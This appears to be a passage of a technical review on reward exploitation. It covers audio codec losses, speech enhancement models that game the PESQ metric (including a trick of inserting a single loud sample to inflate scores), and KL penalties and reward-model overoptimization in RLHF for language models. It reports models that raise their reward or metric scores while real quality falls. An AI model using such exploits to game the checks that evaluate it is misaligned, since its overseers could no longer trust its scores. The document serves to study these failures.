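| 3,000 | 67.0 | 28.5 |
| 6,000 | 83.1 | 12.4 |
| 12,000 | 90.6 | 4.9 |

At 12,000 bits per second, removing the reconstruction loss could gain at most a few points. Even at low bitrates, reducing the loss's weight might work better than removing it. The published Mimi comparison covers only the full mix and no reconstruction loss, so the best weight could lie between them. A version without feature matching would show more directly whether Mimi needed an anchor.

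### How well metrics track listeners

Zeghidour and colleagues chose among SoundStream models by ViSQOL because its scores had agreed closely with listeners' ratings in their early experiments. Défossez and colleagues also found ViSQOL reliable when they changed Mimi's architecture, but not when they changed the training losses. This seriously limits its use for studying reward exploitation, since the usual experiment changes those losses.

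*Evaluating Objective Speech Quality Metrics for Neural Audio Codecs* (Lanzendörfer and Grötschla, 2025) compared common metrics with MUSHRA listening-test scores for six systems, including EnCodec, DAC and Mimi. The test used 11 recordings of clean speech and 11 of speech with background sound. After unreliable raters were excluded, 11 listeners remained for the first set and 17 for the second. The table gives each metric's correlation with the listeners' scores, where 1 is perfect agreement.

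| Metric | Clean speech | Speech with background |
|---|---|---|
| SCOREQ | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| PESQ | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| ViSQOL, speech mode | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| SI-SDR | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| DNSMOS, which needs no original | 0.68 | −0.07 |

PESQ did well on both sets despite its age, and Lanzendörfer and Grötschla recommend using it with SCOREQ, a recent metric. That advice applies only to codecs that were not trained on PESQ, given what de Oliveira and colleagues found with their speech-cleaning model.

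A metric can correlate highly with listeners' ratings and still rank many pairs wrongly. Lanzendörfer and Grötschla also report Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of results. ViSQOL's tau of 0.59 on clean speech means it ordered about 80% of pairs as listeners did, if ties are ignored. Listeners also rated one system much lower than expected, and such an outlier can raise the ordinary correlation even if a metric separates the good systems poorly. Mimi ran at 4,400 bits per second in this study, four times its rate in the reconstruction-loss experiment, so the results don't show which metrics would have detected that improvement.

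Ai and colleagues found a milder mismatch between ViSQOL and listeners' ratings among codecs that all kept reconstruction losses. At 6,000 bits per second, APCodec beat DAC on ViSQOL, 4.07 to 3.81, but their MUSHRA scores were 88.5 and 88.3, well within the margin of error. ViSQOL can still detect some faults caused by the losses. When Ai and colleagues replaced APCodec's adversarial loss with another common form, ViSQOL fell to 3.92 and they heard obvious harsh noise, although a measure of intelligibility rose slightly.

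### What later codecs kept

FlowDec (Welker et al.) makes the opposite choice from Mimi, keeping the reconstruction losses and removing the discriminators and feature matching. It adds a second network, trained on pairs of decoded and original recordings, that makes the decoded audio sound more natural. This network starts from the decoded audio plus random noise and moves it towards a plausible clean recording in a few steps. Because different noise can produce different results, the network doesn't have to output an average of the plausible recordings.

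In two listening tests with 10 and 11 expert listeners, FlowDec scored about the same as versions of DAC retrained at the same bitrates. It generally had a lower SI-SDR than DAC but did better on a measure that compares the statistics of generated and real audio, as the perception-distortion trade-off would predict. FlowDec was trained without a learned critic, so it had no critic's score to exploit. A codec can therefore sound good without a discriminator, just as Mimi sounded good without a reconstruction loss.

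Several codecs from 2025 and 2026 kept SoundStream's three types of loss. *U-Codec* (2025) weights its mel-spectrogram loss at 15, because it strongly affects speech quality, and its adversarial and feature-matching losses at 1 each. *Reducing Linguistic Hallucination in LM-Based Speech Enhancement via Noise-Invariant Acoustic-Semantic Distillation* (2026) uses weights of 15, 1 and 2, in the same order. *DualCodec* (2025), *Reconstruct! Don't Encode* (2026) and *AffectCodec* (2026) also combine a spectrogram loss with discriminators and feature matching.

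U-Codec, DualCodec and the speech-enhancement codec all took their spectrogram loss from DAC, so their choices are only partly independent evidence for the reconstruction loss. They do show that Mimi's result did not make the loss obsolete, even at very low bitrates. *Optimising Neural Speech Codecs for 300bps Communication using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another codec that was first trained with all three losses, then tuned by reinforcement learning.

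## Speech enhancement trained on a quality metric

Speech enhancement removes background noise and other damage from recorded speech. Developers usually make the training data by adding noise to clean recordings, so they can compare every output with the clean original. Many also train on PESQ, a 2001 formula for rating telephone speech, because researchers often rank enhancement models by their PESQ scores. Listeners preferred the version of the Mimi codec that scored lower on a similar formula. Training on PESQ tests the opposite case, whether speech sounds better to listeners when the score rises.

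### How PESQ works

PESQ compares a processed recording with the clean original in five steps:

1. Level alignment scales the two recordings to the same overall power.
2. Time alignment matches up their sounds.
3. A model of hearing converts each recording into a map of how loud it would seem at each pitch and moment.
4. PESQ computes the differences between the two maps, which engineers call disturbances.
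5. It combines the disturbances into one number and converts that number into the predicted listener rating.

PESQ is a hand-built metric for telephone networks, and neural speech enhancement can produce distortions that it was not designed to penalise. The International Telecommunication Union replaced PESQ with POLQA in 2011 and has since withdrawn the PESQ standard, but PESQ remains the usual quality measure in speech enhancement research.

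A perfect copy of the clean recording gets the highest PESQ score and also minimizes a fidelity loss. The risk is that the model learns to produce other outputs that score well on PESQ but sound bad.

### Two ways to train on PESQ

Some operations in PESQ have no usable gradient, so developers can't use the original program directly in a loss. One solution, the torch-pesq package, replaces these operations with smooth approximations. It also skips time alignment, because an enhancement model's output is already aligned with the clean recording. According to de Oliveira and colleagues, the package's developers found that training on PESQ alone worked badly and suggested adding an SI-SDR loss.

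The other solution is to train a neural network to predict PESQ, as Fu, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *MetricGAN*, did. Their discriminator *D* receives an output together with the clean recording. The two networks have these losses:

discriminator loss = (*D*(clean, clean) − 1)² + (*D*(output, clean) − *Q*)²

enhancer loss = (*D*(output, clean) − 1)²

Here *Q* is the output's true PESQ score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. MetricGAN's discriminator learns to predict *Q* for each output, whereas an ordinary discriminator learns to give every output a 0, however good it is. The two networks take turns training, so the discriminator keeps learning from the enhancer's newest outputs.

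Only MetricGAN's approach uses a learned critic, which adds a second source of error. The discriminator can mispredict PESQ scores, and those scores can themselves differ from how listeners would rate the speech. Updating the discriminator helps it predict PESQ but doesn't correct PESQ's own errors, because the discriminator's training labels come from PESQ.

### Training on PESQ alone

In *The PESQetarian*, De Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024) trained a network on torch-pesq with no fidelity loss. For comparison, they trained the same network on squared error, and they tested both versions on VoiceBank-DEMAND, a standard set of noisy recordings. In the table, ESTOI estimates how intelligible the speech is, and the word error rate comes from a speech-recognition program.

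| Version | PESQ | POLQA | SI-SDR (dB) | ESTOI | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy input | 1.97 | 3.11 | 8.4 | 0.79 | 8.3% |
| Trained on squared error | 2.78 | 3.87 | 18.8 | 0.87 | 7.6% |
| Trained on PESQ (the PESQetarian) | 3.82 | 1.46 | −19.8 | 0.84 | 8.5% |

The output's PESQ score of 3.82 would have counted as state of the art, but its SI-SDR of −19.8 decibels means that the part that doesn't match the clean speech has about 95 times as much energy as the part that does. The words were still recognizable, since the recognition program made only slightly more mistakes than on the noisy input. The damage was mostly to the sound, which had high-pitched artifacts.

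Ten audio experts then rated ten samples from 0 to 100, comparing each model's version with the noisy and clean recordings. They gave the PESQetarian the lowest ratings, below even the noisy input. The model clearly exploited PESQ, even though PESQ compares every output with the clean recording.

In a second experiment, De Oliveira and colleagues removed the neural network and adjusted the individual audio samples of six noisy recordings to raise the torch-pesq score. After 25,000 steps, the average PESQ score had risen from 1.91 to 3.76, while POLQA had fallen from 3.46 to 2.73 and SI-SDR from 8.5 to 0.5 decibels. The flaw therefore lies in the metric and can be exploited without a network. For some recordings, the original PESQ score eventually fell while torch-pesq kept improving, so the search had also begun to exploit differences between the two programs.

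### The click trick

To look for more loopholes, de Oliveira and colleagues trained another network to raise PESQ while making SI-SDR as bad as possible. It learned to start each recording with a click so loud that the speech after it was inaudible at any normal volume. The network's PESQ score was still second only to the PESQetarian's.

The researchers then produced the click without a network, by changing the first audio sample of each noisy recording to 666 and leaving the rest unchanged. Audio samples normally lie between −1 and 1. The average PESQ score rose from 1.97 to 3.46, which would have ranked fourth on a public leaderboard in June 2024, although the method removed no noise.

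The trick works because level alignment measures a recording's power by adding up its squared samples. Suppose a three-second recording has 48,000 samples with a typical size of 0.05. Their squares add up to 48,000 × 0.05² = 120, while the click contributes 666², or about 444,000. Level alignment would turn the whole recording down by a factor of about 60 to match the clean recording's power. This also shrinks the noise, so PESQ severely underestimates the disturbance.

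PESQ doesn't detect the click itself for a different reason. It analyses sound in short overlapping windows that fade in from zero, so it multiplies the first sample by zero. An official guide to PESQ recommends half a second of silence at each end of a recording, but the trick does not follow this recommendation.

De Oliveira and colleagues repaired torch-pesq by replacing the sum of the squared samples with the 85th percentile of the squares, multiplied by the recording's length. One extreme sample barely affects a percentile, so the click no longer worked, and the repaired scores still had a correlation of 0.973 with ordinary PESQ. The repair does not fix the weakness that the PESQetarian exploited, which did not involve a click.

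### PESQ mixed with ordinary losses

Few developers train on PESQ alone. A more realistic test is a model that Richter, de Oliveira and Gerkmann (2024), in *Investigating Training Objectives for Generative Speech Enhancement*, trained on three terms:

loss = squared spectrogram error + *α* × absolute waveform error − *α*ₚ × PESQ

The spectrogram here includes phase, so the first two terms both penalise phase errors. The model is related to the diffusion models used for super-resolution, but starts from the noisy recording rather than pure noise. Richter and colleagues trained versions with different PESQ weights and evaluated them with automatic metrics. They concluded that the PESQ term improved perceptual quality.

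The 2026 listening test by de Oliveira and colleagues, described in the introduction, compared three of these models. The metrics in the table are for VoiceBank-DEMAND, but the listener ranking also covers a second, harder test set.

| PESQ weight (*α*ₚ) | PESQ | SI-SDR (dB) | POLQA | Listener ranking strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.91 | 19.43 | 4.32 | 0.534 |
| 0.0005 | 3.56 | 13.21 | 4.40 | 0.371 |
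| 0.001 | 3.73 | 7.70 | 4.22 | 0.095 |

The ranking strengths come from a Bradley-Terry model, which uses paired choices to score the versions on one scale. A version's chance of winning a comparison is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Listeners would therefore choose the version without PESQ over the middle version about 59% of the time, and over the version with the highest PESQ weight about 85% of the time.

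The fidelity losses made a large difference. The version with the highest PESQ weight scored almost as well on PESQ as the PESQetarian, but its SI-SDR was 27 decibels higher. The two models were trained on the same dataset and have similar networks, though they differ in other ways. But the fidelity losses didn't prevent exploitation. Unwanted sound rose from about 1% of the speech energy with no PESQ term to 17% at the highest weight, more than in the noisy input.

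The middle weight is harder to judge. It produced the highest POLQA score, as it had in Richter and colleagues' earlier evaluation, which also included a weight of 0.00025. SCOREQ, a newer neural scorer, also gave slightly higher scores to the middle weight, while DistillMOS, another neural scorer, gave higher scores to the version without PESQ. POLQA may share some of PESQ's errors because it works in a similar way, and it could score only 56% of the VoiceBank-DEMAND files because it needs about three seconds of active speech. On that dataset, listeners were almost evenly split between the middle version and the one without PESQ. A small PESQ term may therefore do little harm on familiar data, but a gain of 0.65 points in PESQ without a clear gain for listeners still fits the definition of reward exploitation.

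The listening test was small but careful. Twelve audio experts sat in a soundproof booth and judged 56 pairs each, including eight pairs that served as practice or checked their attention. They didn't know which model had produced which recording, and they chose the one with the better overall quality. Three people judged each pair. The test has several limits:

- Experts may notice artifacts that ordinary listeners would accept.
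- The listeners heard only the two processed versions, so they could judge quality but not whether a voice had changed.
- The test covered only one trained model at each weight and left out the 0.00025 version.
- Choices between pairs show which version people prefer, but not how large the difference in quality is.

The second test set, EARS-WHAM, contains recordings unlike those in the training data. On these recordings, the versions without PESQ did better with listeners, gaining about 15 percentage points in win rate. The PESQ term still raised PESQ from 1.85 to 2.32 at the highest weight, while SI-SDR fell from 12.67 to 3.23 decibels. One speech-recognition program's word accuracy also dropped from 86.4% to 83.3%.

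A fidelity term might help more if it targeted the measure that gets worse. *Investigating training objective for flow matching-based speech enhancement* (2025) describes a model that uses a weighted sum of PESQ and SI-SDR losses, because training directly on PESQ can cause unnatural distortions. SI-SDR would penalise the PESQetarian's artifacts heavily. The weights would still need to be chosen carefully, since raising PESQ on individual recordings consistently lowered SI-SDR.

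### SEMamba with and without a metric critic

De Oliveira and colleagues also tested the MetricGAN approach using SEMamba, an enhancement model trained with several fidelity losses and a discriminator that predicts PESQ. They retrained one version with the discriminator and one without.

| Test data | Metric critic in training | PESQ | Critic's prediction of PESQ | SI-SDR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
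| Matched (VoiceBank-DEMAND) | No | 3.35 | 3.26 | 20.11 |
| Matched (VoiceBank-DEMAND) | Yes | 3.42 | 3.34 | 19.70 |
| Mismatched (EARS-WHAM) | No | 2.21 | 1.78 | 12.06 |
| Mismatched (EARS-WHAM) | Yes | 2.16 | 1.75 | 9.96 |

The critic raised PESQ by 0.07 points on matched data and lowered it by 0.05 on mismatched data. Across both datasets, listeners preferred the version trained without the critic (*p* = .030). Most of this preference came from the mismatched recordings, and on matched data the two versions did about equally well.

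The drop in PESQ on mismatched data looks more like poor generalisation than exploitation, because the critic's own score didn't rise there. The critic had learned only from VoiceBank-DEMAND and predicted PESQ poorly on other data. On EARS-WHAM, the version without the critic raised PESQ from 1.24 for the noisy input to 2.21, but the critic's predictions rose only from 1.61 to 1.78. Adding a learned critic can therefore make a model worse on new data, even by the metric it was trained to improve.

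A high PESQ score can also come from processing outside the model. *An Investigation of Incorporating Mamba for Speech Enhancement* (2024) introduced SEMamba, whose PESQ score rose from 3.55 to 3.69 with PCS, a contrast-stretching technique. But its score on CBAK, a predicted rating of how little the background noise intrudes, fell from 3.95 to 3.63. De Oliveira and colleagues found that PESQ accounts for 69% of the variation in CBAK, so CBAK would normally rise with PESQ.

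### The case for metric losses

Some earlier listening tests favoured models trained on PESQ. *Learning with Learned Loss Function* (Fu, Liao and Tsao, 2019) trained a network called Quality-Net to predict PESQ, then froze it. The researchers trained an enhancer on squared error, then tuned it to raise Quality-Net's score. On VoiceBank, the tuning raised true PESQ from 2.53 to 2.71 and barely changed a measure of intelligibility. Fifteen listeners compared 20 pairs of recordings and preferred the tuned enhancer (*p* = 0.00027).

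Those gains depended on stopping training early. With more training, Quality-Net's predictions kept rising but true PESQ began to fall, because the enhancer was producing sounds that were not in Quality-Net's training data. Fu and colleagues could detect this by calculating PESQ directly, but developers who train on a predictor of human ratings have no formula to check against and would need new listening tests.

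MetricGAN was designed to solve this problem by updating the predictor. Its enhancer trained on the discriminator's score alone, with no fidelity loss. In tests by Fu and colleagues, MetricGAN averaged 2.13 on PESQ, compared with 2.03 for the same network trained on absolute error and 2.00 for one trained on absolute error and an ordinary discriminator. Intelligibility also rose slightly. Fifteen listeners preferred MetricGAN to both alternatives by statistically significant margins.

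This seems to contradict the PESQetarian result, since both models were trained without a fidelity loss. A likely explanation is that MetricGAN's output was much more constrained. It multiplied each part of the noisy spectrogram by a number between 0.05 and 1, so it could only turn parts of the input down, not add a click or a high-pitched tone that was absent from the recording. The PESQetarian could output any spectrogram. MetricGAN's PESQ gain was also much smaller, and small gains are less likely to come from extreme outputs. No experiment has compared the two designs with everything else held equal.

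*MetricGAN+* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) raised the PESQ score on VoiceBank-DEMAND to 3.15, compared with 2.86 for MetricGAN and 2.71 for the same kind of network trained on squared error. One change was to show the discriminator more outputs from earlier in training. PESQ was 2.82 with none of these old outputs, 3.02 with a tenth of them, and 3.05 with a fifth. Without old examples, the discriminator may lose its ability to predict their PESQ scores and give the enhancer misleading gradients.

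MetricGAN+ did not do better on every measure. Its CBAK score was 3.16, below the 3.28 of the network trained on squared error. Its developers attribute this to a limit on how far the model can turn noise down. They did not run a listening test. In later measurements by Richter and colleagues, MetricGAN+ barely improved SI-SDR, from 8.4 decibels for the noisy input to 8.5, but it raised POLQA from 3.11 to 3.72. Its POLQA score was also higher than that of Conv-TasNet, another enhancement model, which had an SI-SDR of 19.1 decibels. If POLQA is accurate, MetricGAN+ gained some real quality along with its PESQ score.

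Abdulatif, Cao and Yang (2022) provide the best metric-based evidence for combining a PESQ critic with fidelity losses, in *CMGAN*. Their loss weights spectrogram error and waveform error at 1 each, and a MetricGAN-style critic at 0.01. They removed or replaced one part at a time. Segmental SNR in the table is the ratio of speech to error, averaged over short stretches of the recording.

| Version | PESQ | Segmental SNR (dB) |
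|---|---|---|
| Full CMGAN | 3.41 | 11.10 |
| No critic | 3.24 | 10.56 |
| Ordinary discriminator instead | 3.28 | 10.75 |
| No waveform loss | 3.45 | 9.71 |

The critic improved both measures, so at this weight it didn't trade accuracy for PESQ. Removing the waveform loss raised PESQ slightly but lowered segmental SNR by 1.4 decibels, so this fidelity loss had kept the model from improving PESQ at the expense of the waveform. Abdulatif and colleagues ran this comparison on VoiceBank-DEMAND, the same data used to train the critic. SEMamba's critic appeared to help on that data but do harm on other data, so CMGAN's result may not carry over to other recordings.

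### Tuning on predicted listener scores

Since 2024, several groups have replaced PESQ with neural networks that predict human ratings directly, such as NISQA, DNSMOS and UTMOS. These learned critics score speech without the clean recording and usually stay fixed while the enhancer trains. Researchers typically start from a trained enhancer and tune it with reinforcement learning.

Kumar, Perrault and Williamson (2024), in *Using RLHF to align speech enhancement approaches to mean-opinion quality scores*, used the improvement in NISQA as the reward and restrained tuning with a squared-error loss against the clean recording and a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. For CMGAN, NISQA rose from 4.65 to 4.73, SI-SDR rose from 20.02 to 20.28 decibels and PESQ stayed at 3.39. For MetricGAN+, NISQA rose from 3.99 to 4.08 and SI-SDR from 7.98 to 9.57 decibels, but PESQ fell from 3.15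 to 3.12.

These small gains show no sign of exploitation, though nobody listened to the results. Kumar and colleagues didn't remove either restraint, so their experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. They also used a very low learning rate, which would limit exploitation by itself. Using PESQ as the reward gave almost the same NISQA score, 4.72, so the choice of reward hardly mattered at this strength.

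In *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, Alavi and Williamson (2026) tuned a small enhancer without a fidelity loss or a KL penalty. They used three versions of a scorer called SSL-MOS: the ordinary one, one trained to give lower scores to sounds that had fooled earlier versions, and one trained to give lower scores to randomly altered sounds. The table gives the change from the untuned enhancer.

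| Scorer used as the reward | Reward | PESQ | SI-SDR (dB) | NISQA | DNSMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +0.263 | −0.226 | −6.1 | +0.335 | −0.075 |
| Trained on sounds that fooled it | +0.269 | −0.034 | −5.8 | +0.300 | −0.076 |
| Trained on random alterations | +0.334 | +0.019 | −5.7 | +0.468 | −0.075 |

With the ordinary scorer, the reward rose while PESQ, SI-SDR and intelligibility fell, which is the usual pattern of exploitation. The two hardened scorers prevented most of the drop in PESQ but almost none of the drop in SI-SDR, so hardening the scorer didn't replace the missing fidelity loss in this experiment. NISQA rose in all three cases, so a developer relying on it would not have noticed the problem. This experiment also had no listening test, and PESQ changes varied a lot between training runs.

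Other researchers use several metrics at once, so that a model can't score well by exploiting just one. In *FlowSE-GRPO*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) first tuned a model on DNSMOS alone. Its score rose from about 3.36 to 3.59 within 1,500 steps, an increase they call implausible and attribute to reward hacking. They then added two rewards that compare the output with the clean recording, one for the speaker's voice and one for what is said. These work as loose fidelity terms, since a wrong voice or a wrong word should lower them.

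With all three rewards, DNSMOS still reached 3.549, and both of the other scores improved. The result depended on the weights. The researchers tried four weights for DNSMOS and found that high ones made training focus too much on it, while low ones barely improved it. Their evidence that the combination reduced exploitation is weak because they judged the final model mainly by the metrics it had trained on. Its DNSMOS score was also not much lower than the 3.59 they had found implausible.

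Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) provide the missing listening test in *Post-Training Speech Enhancement Language Models with Perceptual Rewards*. They tuned UniSE, a model that generates speech as a sequence of codec entries, with a KL penalty and one of four rewards. The combined reward summed DNSMOS, UTMOS and the accuracy of a speech recogniser's transcript. Twenty-one people heard the noisy recording and two enhanced versions, and chose the better enhanced version. The Elo ratings in the table come from all the comparisons, and higher is better.

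| Reward | Elo rating | Wins against the untuned model |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1571 | 71.4% |
| Transcript accuracy only | 1541 | 40.0% |
| UTMOS only | 1494 | 51.7% |
| None (untuned model) | 1476 | – |
| DNSMOS only | 1335 | 33.3% |

Tuning on DNSMOS alone made the speech sound worse to listeners than no tuning, even with a KL penalty. The combined reward did best, although it included DNSMOS at full weight. The individual percentages are rough because each person judged about ten pairs, giving some 210 choices across ten pairings. The model tuned on transcript accuracy lost most of its direct comparisons with the untuned model but still has a higher Elo rating, which suggests a lot of noise. The listeners also had no clean recording to compare against, so they could have missed slight changes to a voice.

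The choice of scorer also seems to matter. Alavi and Williamson trained models to make small changes to speech that would raise a scorer's rating. An attack succeeded if the rating rose by more than 0.3 points and at least one of four other measures, such as intelligibility or SI-SDR, got worse. The attacks succeeded on 90% of recordings with NISQA, 21% with SSL-MOS, 14% with DNSMOS and 6% with UTMOS. This agrees with the listening test by Berdoz and colleagues, where UTMOS was a safer reward than DNSMOS. But these attacks were mild, and Alavi and Williamson cite a stronger one that severely degraded clean speech without lowering its UTMOS score.

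## KL penalties in training from human feedback

Tuning a speech model on DNSMOS made it sound worse to listeners even with a KL penalty. The penalty is more common in language models, where developers can rarely use a fidelity loss because a request for advice or a poem has no single correct response to compare with the output. The KL penalty instead compares the model with an earlier version of itself.

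### The objective and its optimum

RLHF trains a language model to maximise this quantity, averaged over many prompts:

average reward − *β* × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

The reward is the reward model's score, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The reference model is usually the language model as it was just before reinforcement learning, after supervised training on example responses. For one prompt, the KL divergence is:

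KL = sum over all responses *y* of *π*(*y*) × ln(*π*(*y*) / *π*ᵣ(*y*))

Here *π*(*y*) is the probability that the trained model gives response *y*, and *π*ᵣ(*y*) is the reference model's probability. The divergence is zero if the two models' probabilities all match and positive otherwise. If the reference model gives each of two responses a 50% probability and training changes these to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. Programs can't sum over every possible text, so they estimate the divergence from the responses the model produces. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they usually spread the penalty over the tokens (words or parts of words) and add the reward only at the end of the response.

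The best possible model under this objective has a simple form, which Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, use as a starting point:

*π*(*y*) = *π*ᵣ(*y*) × exp(reward / *β*) / *Z*

*Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives response A 90% of the time and response B 10% of the time, and the reward model scores B one point higher.

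| *β* | Increase in the odds of B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 23% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 times | 45% |
| 0.2 | 148 times | 94% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 times | 99.96% |

If B's extra point is an error by the reward model, the trained model exploits it at every value of *β*. Raising *β*, like raising the weight on a fidelity loss, reduces the exploitation but doesn't end it. The exception is a response the reference model would never give. Its probability stays at zero whatever its reward, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. This offers little protection in practice, because language models normally give every possible text at least a tiny probability.

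### Faults in the reference model

Staying close to the reference model also preserves its mistakes. Suppose the reference model answers a question wrongly 90% of the time, and the reward model gives the wrong answer and the right one the same reward. The optimal model then multiplies both answers' probabilities by the same factor, exp(reward / *β*), so it is still wrong nine times for every time it is right. A loss that compared the output with the correct answer would remove the error.

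This can make the penalty harmful. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) examines training with an automatic checker that accepts some wrong outputs. In one setting, training without a penalty reduced the share of wrong outputs among those accepted, and accuracy reached 97.8%. Raising the penalty's weight, *β*, to 0.3 restored the base model's mix of right and wrong outputs, and accuracy fell to 82.1%. In other settings, training without the penalty made the model exploit the checker every time. The penalty therefore helps only if the base model's mix is better than the one that training without the penalty would produce.

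The KL penalty also applies when training removes a known fault. If the reference model gives a harmful response 20% of the time, eliminating that response and keeping the others in proportion produces a KL divergence of −ln 0.8, or 0.22 nats. The optimal model would still give the harmful response occasionally, because any finite reward leaves it with some probability. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes a resulting trade-off in which making bad outputs rarer lowers the objective once training is near the optimum.

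### How real quality changes with distance

Later work builds on Gao and colleagues' measurements of how real quality changes as a language model moves away from its starting point. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, and trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. They then optimised language models against the proxies using either reinforcement learning or best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest.

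They write *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and fitted these curves to the gold score:

best-of-*n*: gold score = *d* × (*A* − *B* × *d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d* × (*A* − *B* × ln *d*)

*A* and *B* are constants that depend on the method and the proxy. *A* describes the early gains, and *B* describes how quickly they turn into losses. With best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at a distance of *d* = *A*/(2*B*) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. With reinforcement learning, the score peaks at *d* = exp(*A*/*B* − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

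Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-*n* curve using data up to *n* = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results well up to *n* = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement-learning curve is less exact because its slope is infinite at the start.

Larger proxies had a smaller *B*, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from the training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

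Most of these experiments had no KL penalty. When the researchers added one, the proxy score at a given KL divergence rose but the gold score did not, which widened the gap between the proxy's score and real quality. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Their training algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update can move the model, which may have reduced the need for a KL penalty.

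A KL penalty that works like early stopping can still be useful if it stops the model near peak quality. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, people gave poor ratings to models trained with a KL coefficient *β* of either 0 or 2, as we would expect if the models with no penalty went past the peak and those with the large penalty barely changed.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar behaviour in methods such as DPO, which learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these methods when GPT-4's judgements were the measure of quality. The models overoptimised even though DPO's loss has a built-in KL term.

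Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the test with newer models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B against a 14-billion-parameter judge, which was itself trained on scores from a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They tried KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and found similar reward hacking at every weight when the larger model scored the results. None of these weights separated real gains from false ones, though a heavy enough penalty would have stopped the hacking by keeping the model from changing at all.

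### Rare outputs with extreme rewards

Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL penalty can fail completely when rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. If the reference model's outputs have such rewards, some model has an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the reference model as close to zero as you like. If the extreme rewards come from errors, this model may be no better than the reference model.

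Suppose one useless output has a reward of 10⁶ and a reference probability of 10⁻¹². Raising its probability to 10⁻³ adds about 1,000 to the average reward. The KL divergence is:

0.001 × ln(10⁻³ / 10⁻¹²) + 0.999 × ln 0.999 ≈ 0.02 nats

The penalty is so small because 999 of every 1,000 outputs are the same as before. *β* would have to exceed about 50,000 for the penalty to outweigh the gain. The next table shows the penalty for raising the average reward by 1,000 using other outputs, if the reference probability falls with the square of the reward.

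| Reward of the output | Reference probability | New probability | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.000001 | 0.00003 |

The more extreme the reward, the less KL divergence a policy needs to exploit it, unless the reward distribution has a light tail. If the probability fell exponentially with the reward, an output with a reward of 10⁶ might have a reference probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Producing that output once in every 1,000 responses would then add about 1,000 nats of KL divergence.

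Unlike a KL penalty, a squared-error loss penalizes an output according to its distance from the correct one. Suppose the critic's error adds *g* points for each unit of distance *D*, and the model produces the bad output with probability *p*. The average gain is *p* × *g* × *D* and the average penalty is *p* × *D*². Making the output rarer shrinks both by the same factor, so exploiting the error increases the model's total score only if *D* is less than *g*. With *g* = 1, an error worth 10⁶ points would require a distance of 10⁶ and incur a penalty of 10¹² each time. Squared error does not prevent exploitation if the critic gives an enormous score to an output very close to the correct one.

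The theorem shows that such a model exists, but not that training would produce it. A run that sampled a million responses would almost certainly never include an output with a probability of 10⁻¹², so it would provide no direct evidence of the huge reward. Kwa and colleagues think that training is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL divergence than to produce a model with a divergence near zero. They note that a bounded or light-tailed reward rules out this failure, although capping the reward can cause other problems. For example, a stock-trading program with capped rewards would treat a large loss and a ruinous one the same.

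The researchers tested two open reward models for heavy tails, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed. It was less clear whether its scores for random strings of tokens were light-tailed too. The best string found in a search for unusually high scores scored about 1.9 points above the average for the Llama model's texts. But the Llama model was so unlikely to produce this string that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. A stronger search might still find a string that exploits the reward model more effectively.

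A KL penalty can fail even when the reward model's errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the penalty improves real quality without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. But Gao and colleagues saw real quality fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and quality are not independent in practice. For example, a reward model might be accurate for very good and very bad responses but make large errors on mediocre ones. Mediocre responses would then get most of the highest scores, even if the errors averaged zero at every level of quality.

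### Training on good text alongside the reward

The closest equivalent of a fidelity loss in language models is a supervised loss, −ln *π*(*y*), which falls as the model gives a known good text *y* a higher probability. The developers of InstructGPT added this kind of loss in a method called PPO-ptx:

average reward − *β* × KL + *γ* × average log-probability of pretraining text

The last term uses text from the model's original training data, so it protects the model's general language ability but doesn't compare a response with the right answer to the same prompt.

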